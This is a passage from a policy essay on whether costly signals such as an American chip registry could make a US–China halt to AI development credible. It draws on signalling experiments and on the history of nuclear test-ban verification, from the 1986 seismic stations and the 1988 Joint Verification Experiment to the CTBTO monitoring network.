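But the comparison may understate how effective the weapons are, because governments have reason to station them where they most fear an attack. Governments also kept some deployments secret, and an enemy can't respond to a signal it doesn't see. Finally, the alliance may already have been so convincing that the weapons added little. The United States and China have no agreement to halt AI development, so halt infrastructure would have to be convincing without an established promise behind it.

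Nuclear technology is a closer parallel because a country can use it for electricity or bombs, just as it could use a chip registry to halt AI development or to race ahead. Statistical work on countries that developed nuclear capacity found that costly signals did not seem to affect whether other states thought those countries wanted energy or weapons. The leader's background seemed to matter more. Countries led by former rebels were more likely to become targets in military disputes.

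History provides hardly any tests of sunk costs alone. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) examined the examples international relations scholars usually cite and found almost no clear-cut cases. This does not show that a sunk cost would fail as a signal, but it leaves little support for the claim that governments have often reassured or deterred rivals by spending money they could not recover.

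The evidence for tied hands is also thinner than the theory suggests. As Quek notes, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that leaders' fear of punishment by their own public was crucial in any of them. Fuhrmann and Sechser's result is more favourable to tied hands, but it concerns alliances, which are formal commitments that last for years, while a threat in a crisis may last only days. A treaty to halt AI would be more like an alliance than a crisis threat.

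Some fairly cheap signals seem to have impressed a rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that President Kennedy's measures during the Berlin crisis were cheap, but according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis they were more than Khrushchev had expected. In the Cuban crisis the following year, Khrushchev was warned by the reports about American hospitals, by the higher alert, and also by an American journalist who told Soviet agents that an invasion was close.

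Signals that require little sacrifice may therefore be more persuasive when they are consistent with one another. That consistency would be hard to achieve with an American chip registry, because Chinese officials would also see the remote-access rule and the chip bills in Congress, which signal the opposite.

### Recent tests of promises

The newest studies focus more on promises, though none involves AI. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people trusted a promise more, and acted on it more often, if it had taken its sender more effort to make. However, the senders who had made the extra effort were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked the recipients directly, they did not say they thought the higher-effort promises were more reliable.

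Here, receivers responded to a cost that carried little information, whereas in Quek's games they largely ignored one that was informative. Together the two results suggest that people don't consistently work out who would pay a cost and why. A bluffing state might therefore win undeserved trust with an expensive and visible halt programme.

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) gave 1,515 American adults a scenario about military build-ups by China and Japan, in which a country broke an earlier commitment to peace. Breaking it made people less willing to believe that country's later commitments, and the damage was greater for China, a rival of the United States, than for Japan, an ally. Takei concludes that the prospect of such damage can help make assurances credible, with some limitations.

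This supports tying hands. If China publicly promised to halt and American inspectors caught it cheating, Americans would probably trust it less afterwards, and Beijing would know this in advance. But the penalty might be bearable, since Takei's participants still wanted to cooperate on shared problems with a country whose word they doubted. That willingness could help a halt survive other disputes, but it might also let a cheating state keep much of the cooperation it valued. A project that nobody discovered would not damage its reputation.

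Other recent work on reassurance concerns allies. *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis* (2025), for example, surveyed South Koreans about which military and diplomatic measures would convince them that the United States would protect them. The same measure could reassure an ally and alarm a rival considering a halt, because the ally wants to know that Washington will act and the rival wants to know that it won't.

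Doubts about American politics may affect both. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* describes research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that public polarisation lowers foreigners' trust in the United States whichever party controls the White House or Congress. A change of president would therefore not be enough to restore that trust, which is a further difficulty for a halt that has to last through several elections.

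### Applying the evidence to a halt

No published experiment appears to have tested halt infrastructure or any other costly signal of restraint in AI development. Experiments on threats can show how people respond to cost in general, but a state can secretly break a promise to halt, so Quek's finding that a high sunk cost makes a threat more believable may overstate how much the same cost would add to the credibility of that promise.

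Nearly all the participants in these experiments were Americans, and few held office. Several studies used invented countries so that existing opinions would not affect the answers. This helps isolate the effect of a signal's cost, but it also removes the history a Chinese official would have in mind when reading an American signal. The studies of Iran and the Arctic suggest that such history matters a great deal.

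Participants in the threat experiments also learned the cost directly and usually had no reason to think the sender had another purpose for the spending. Beijing would have to estimate what Washington had paid, then subtract the registry's value for catching smugglers. If people often miss the meaning of a cost that an experimenter states plainly, they are unlikely to do better when they have to estimate it themselves.

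Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing an American chip registry to Chinese foreign-policy specialists and varying its cost, whether it covered American data centres, and whether Chinese inspectors could check it. They could also tell only some specialists about its use in export control. A parallel survey in Washington could describe a Chinese registry. Specialists might give the answers they thought their government wanted, so the differences between versions would be more informative than the overall level of trust. If access for inspectors changed people's minds and higher spending did not, a government would know to offer access.

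## Verification systems built before the treaties they served

Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to stop nuclear testing. Neither superpower wanted to stop unless it could detect the other's tests, and underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes without good instruments. Scientists and governments set up three monitoring projects before the treaties they were meant to serve came into force. These are the closest precedents for halt infrastructure, and some of the records show how the other side reacted.

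In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The American and Soviet militaries did not trust seismographs, which record vibrations in the ground, to detect small underground explosions. In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, and American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

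### The seismic stations of 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and asked President Reagan to do the same. Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The aim, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban.

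American scientists began setting up the first station on 9 July, only six weeks after the agreement. The three Soviet stations surrounded the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan at distances of 200 to 300 km. The scientists first used portable seismographs on the surface, then in 1987 put more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background vibration. Three similar stations around the Nevada test site began operating in early 1988. Each group of three could detect an explosion of about 10 tonnes, 1/15,000 of the treaty limit.

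NRDC, an American charity, expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. Because it was paying much of the bill for monitoring the Soviet halt, the money showed little about Moscow's intentions. Moscow's main concession was to let Americans with scientific instruments into a region it had kept closed. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, published Kremlin papers on the decision and reported that the Soviet military strongly opposed it. To satisfy the military, the scientists agreed to turn off the monitors if testing resumed. The stations could therefore help confirm the halt, but the Americans could not use them to study Soviet weapons.

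The party leadership also wanted publicity. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a resolution dated the day the Americans began work, instructed the propaganda department to promote the project in *Pravda* and on television. A government would want its rival to notice such a step whether it was sincere or bluffing.

American officials and politicians disagreed about what the stations meant. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public, while NRDC said that others in the government had quietly helped it. Les Aspin and other moderates in the House of Representatives thought the stations might signal a real change in the Soviet attitude to verification. On 8 August the House voted for a binding moratorium for the first time, which would have stopped funding for all but the smallest nuclear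 tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate. NRDC credited its project with the House vote, but this probably overstates the project's influence, since campaigners had been calling for an end to testing for years.

Reagan's thinking is harder to determine. Амрамина and Пилипенко (2018) report in their history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, that in October 1986 he accepted that Gorbachev was serious about ending tests but still refused to join the moratorium. They think the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April had made Gorbachev more convincing. The stations may also have helped, but the Soviet documents that Hoffman published can't show how Reagan weighed the stations, and no equivalent American record seems to be public.

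Washington was also slow to offer the same access in return. When Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to choose sites for the Nevada stations, the State Department would not let them into the state. The administration would admit them only if they watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred way to measure explosions. They declined and chose the sites from material their American colleagues supplied. Амрамина и Пилипенко ask whether Washington was using verification as an excuse to keep testing. Their own institute ran the Soviet half of the project, so they are not neutral, but Soviet officials could easily have had the same suspicion.

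The stations did nothing to make the Soviet halt last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and had carried out 16 tests by that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. The resumption doesn't prove that Gorbachev had been bluffing, because the United States had kept testing throughout the halt.

They were more useful for settling the argument about the 1974 treaty. Scientists found that the rock around Semipalatinsk absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock in Nevada does, so at the same distance, the waves from a Soviet explosion should be more than twice as strong as those from an equal American one. Analysts who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada standard had therefore overestimated their power. After further measurements in 1988, Soviet and American specialists concluded that the tests at Semipalatinsk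 had never exceeded the 150-kiloton limit.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

By 1987 the two governments were working on verification themselves. At a summit that December they agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would explode one nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion's power. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

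The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into the ground close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter, which let scientists calculate the size of the explosion. Many seismologists preferred seismographs, because CORRTEX did not work well below about 75 kilotons and required foreign scientists to be at the test site beforehand.

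There seems to be no public figure for the total cost of the experiment. Both countries had to fly specialists and equipment to the other side of the world, but the greater sacrifice was again in secrecy, because each government let its rival's weapons scientists put instruments next to one of its bombs. The National Archives lists American files on the experiment that include a memo on "JVE Intrusiveness Issues" and an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". The problem isn't clear from the titles, but officials were probably worried that the cable would also pick up signals that could reveal the bomb's design to the visitors.

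On the day of the second test, Reagan said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX, the American method, was effective and not intrusive, and that this should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library 1988). He drew no conclusion about Soviet intentions in that statement.

The scientists remembered the experiment differently. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had imagined Soviet people in a completely different way. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* includes both accounts in a history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. The accounts are good evidence that the scientists came to trust each other, but they can't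 show that the experiment changed either government's opinion of the other.

The experiment led to a binding agreement about two years later, ending a dispute that had lasted well over a decade. In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. The protocol allowed inspections at test sites and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country's own network. The treaty was ratified later that year.

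However, this success depended on conditions that a halt to AI might not have. Before the two governments agreed to the experiment, relations had already improved and both wanted to settle the dispute. The treaty also required little of them, since they could continue testing below 150 kilotons, and the United States did so until 1992. Reagan's administration had also cited verification as a reason for rejecting a complete test ban, but better verification did not quickly lead to one. Chip monitoring could similarly remove one objection to a halt and leave others in place. If a government had always said it would halt once it could check its rival's compliance, then refused when it could, the rival would at least learn that verification had not been the main obstacle.

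### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and nine of these ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

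The treaty's members set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system in advance. It is usually known by the initials of the organisation it will become, the CTBTO. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 45 | 50 |
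| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to add detail | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

The system will also have 16 laboratories to analyse radioactive samples. The stations and laboratories are in 89 countries, including China, where the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station in 2025.

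From 1997 to 2025 the commission's budgets totalled about $3.15 billion, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Only about $558 million was for installing and upgrading stations. The rest went mostly on running the system, including a data centre, a communications network and preparations for inspections. The 2025 budget was $139 million, less than a quarter of the $630 million a year that a generous American halt programme might cost.

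The network shows how expensive it is to keep a verification system ready for decades. Some of the equipment is past its useful life, but in late 2025 the members froze the budget in cash terms for the next two years. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the budget would buy about 6 per cent less after two years. The European Union is concerned about the freeze and has urged countries to pay what they owe, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A chip registry would face similar pressure if governments paid for it for years without agreeing to a halt.

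### Paying for a treaty without ratifying it

The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, but the United States kept helping to pay for the network. Its share of the budget in 2016 was 22.47 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security*. At the same share, it would owe about $31 million of the 2025 budget. It has also paid to run the stations on its territory, and it hosts more of them than any other country.

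American support for the CTBTO has been unsteady. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Funding for CTBTO Lags* that the government provided $14.4 million in 2006, when the CTBTO had asked for $22 million. Congress later passed a law restricting funding for the CTBTO, and in June 2026 Bill Foster, the co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, proposed to repeal the restriction.

The United States has a strong reason to fund the CTBTO even if it never ratifies the treaty. Officials told The Washington Times (2007) that American intelligence could not place its own instruments in countries such as Iran and China, but the CTBTO could build stations there because those countries had signed the treaty. Other governments may also trust the CTBTO's findings more because it is neutral. The United States pays about $31 million a year for data from a worldwide system that would cost it far more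 to build alone and that it might not be able to build without other countries.

In the signalling model's terms, the private benefit is probably larger than the American contribution, so the payments are almost useless as evidence of whether Washington intends to ratify.

Moscow does not seem to find the American payments reassuring. Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty not being in force and say that Washington does not want international limits on its freedom to act, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). They have an obvious reason to shift blame, since Russia has withdrawn its own ratification. But they can make this accusation without having to explain away more than 25 years of American payments. The public record does not clearly show how Chinese leaders have interpreted those payments. China has also hosted and helped pay for the network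 without ratifying the treaty, so Beijing knows from experience that a government can do this.

### What the network has been good for

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was far from complete at the time. Seismic stations still located the explosion within hours, and about two weeks later a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with it. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no stations, so the network can work without the cooperation of the country it monitors.

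The data has many civilian uses too. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the members agreed to send it to tsunami warning centres. Stations tracked radioactive material from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and ocean microphones helped searchers find an Argentine submarine that sank in 2017. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Germany praised the network at a 2025 conference for its warnings of earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis. These uses help sustain funding when ratification seems far away.

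The network's role in preventing testing is less clear. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, several years before the CTBTO's staff started work, so the network can't have caused either decision. It probably makes the halt easier to maintain, because each country knows the network would detect any sizeable test by another.

The network may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, wrote in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data was inconclusive.

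An inspection at Lop Nur might have settled the question, but the CTBTO can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty comes into force. In the meantime, it has bought equipment, trained inspectors and planned a large exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. Inspectors trained early for an AI halt would also have to wait for an agreement to take effect before they could inspect anything.

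In the meantime, Washington and Beijing can each keep their existing suspicions. President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear tests "on an equal basis", and in May 2026 his energy secretary did not rule out explosive ones, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). The United States could therefore resume explosive testing while remaining a main funder of the system that verifies the halt.

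### Why chips would be harder to monitor

A seismograph can record an underground explosion from hundreds of kilometres away, well outside the country where it happens. Apart from explosions, it reveals mainly earthquakes and mining. The heat from a data centre can show that chips are running, but not what they are doing. To find that out, inspectors would have to examine the chips or the connections between them, which could reveal much more than a seismograph does.

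| What inspectors use | What they want to know | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| A distant seismograph | Whether there was an explosion, and roughly how large | Very little about weapons or industry |
| A cable beside the bomb | How large the explosion was | Possibly details of the bomb's design |
| A chip registry | Whether any chips are missing | How much computing power each company has, and where |
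| Checks on running chips | Whether a company is training a new model | Research methods, customers and military projects |

This table suggests that the test-ban network is too optimistic a model for AI. Countries agreed to host its stations partly because the stations revealed so little. Checks on running chips are more like the cable used in 1988, which the superpowers accepted only for particular tests. But the chip checks would have to continue for as long as the halt lasted.

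The Soviet authorities resisted even the seismographs. They insisted on the switch-off rule and kept the visiting Americans off the test site. In the same period, their censors cut articles about the size of Soviet tests out of Western journals in Soviet libraries, even those arguing that the Soviet Union had kept within the limit. A military that guards information so closely would be much more reluctant to let foreigners check its AI chips.

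A government may refuse an inspection to hide its weakness. In 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had arranged the seismic stations, proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret site where the Pentagon claimed there were lasers that could attack satellites. Hoffman found that party officials objected because the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the Central Committee turned the proposal down. When Americans visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel saw lasers no stronger than those Western factories could buy, which showed that the American claims had been greatly exaggerated. Chinese officials might likewise refuse to open a data centre because its chips were worse than Washington believed, and Washington could take the refusal as a sign of a secret project.

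Inspectors can reduce this problem by measuring as little as possible. In July 1989 Velikhov also brought American scientists aboard a Soviet cruiser on the Black Sea to test whether their radiation detectors could tell if a missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Soviets feared that the visitors would learn too much about the warhead's design and rehearsed the visit for weeks, but the scientists only needed a yes or no answer. Inspectors in an AI halt could aim for similarly narrow answers, at least at sites where every chip is supposed to be off.

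Seismologists also have a better idea of how much a cheat can hide. A country can muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Theorists had predicted that this could weaken the vibrations by a factor of about 200, but an American experiment in 1966 achieved a factor of about 60, and a larger Soviet one in 1976 about 30. If stations can detect 10 tonnes, muffling by a factor of 60 would hide an explosion of up to about 600 tonnes, and the weakening is smaller still at high frequencies. For AI, the amount a cheat can hide keeps changing, because the computing power a secret project needs falls every year.

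The experiments of the 1980s are still worth copying. American and Chinese engineers could jointly test location checks, seals and power meters at one ordinary data centre in each country. They would find out which checks worked and what secrets the checks exposed, and neither government would have to agree to a halt first. Scientists outside government could start the work, as they did in 1986, although they would need permission from both governments and from the companies that owned the chips. Each government would also learn from how much access its rival allowed and whether it let the inspectors come back.
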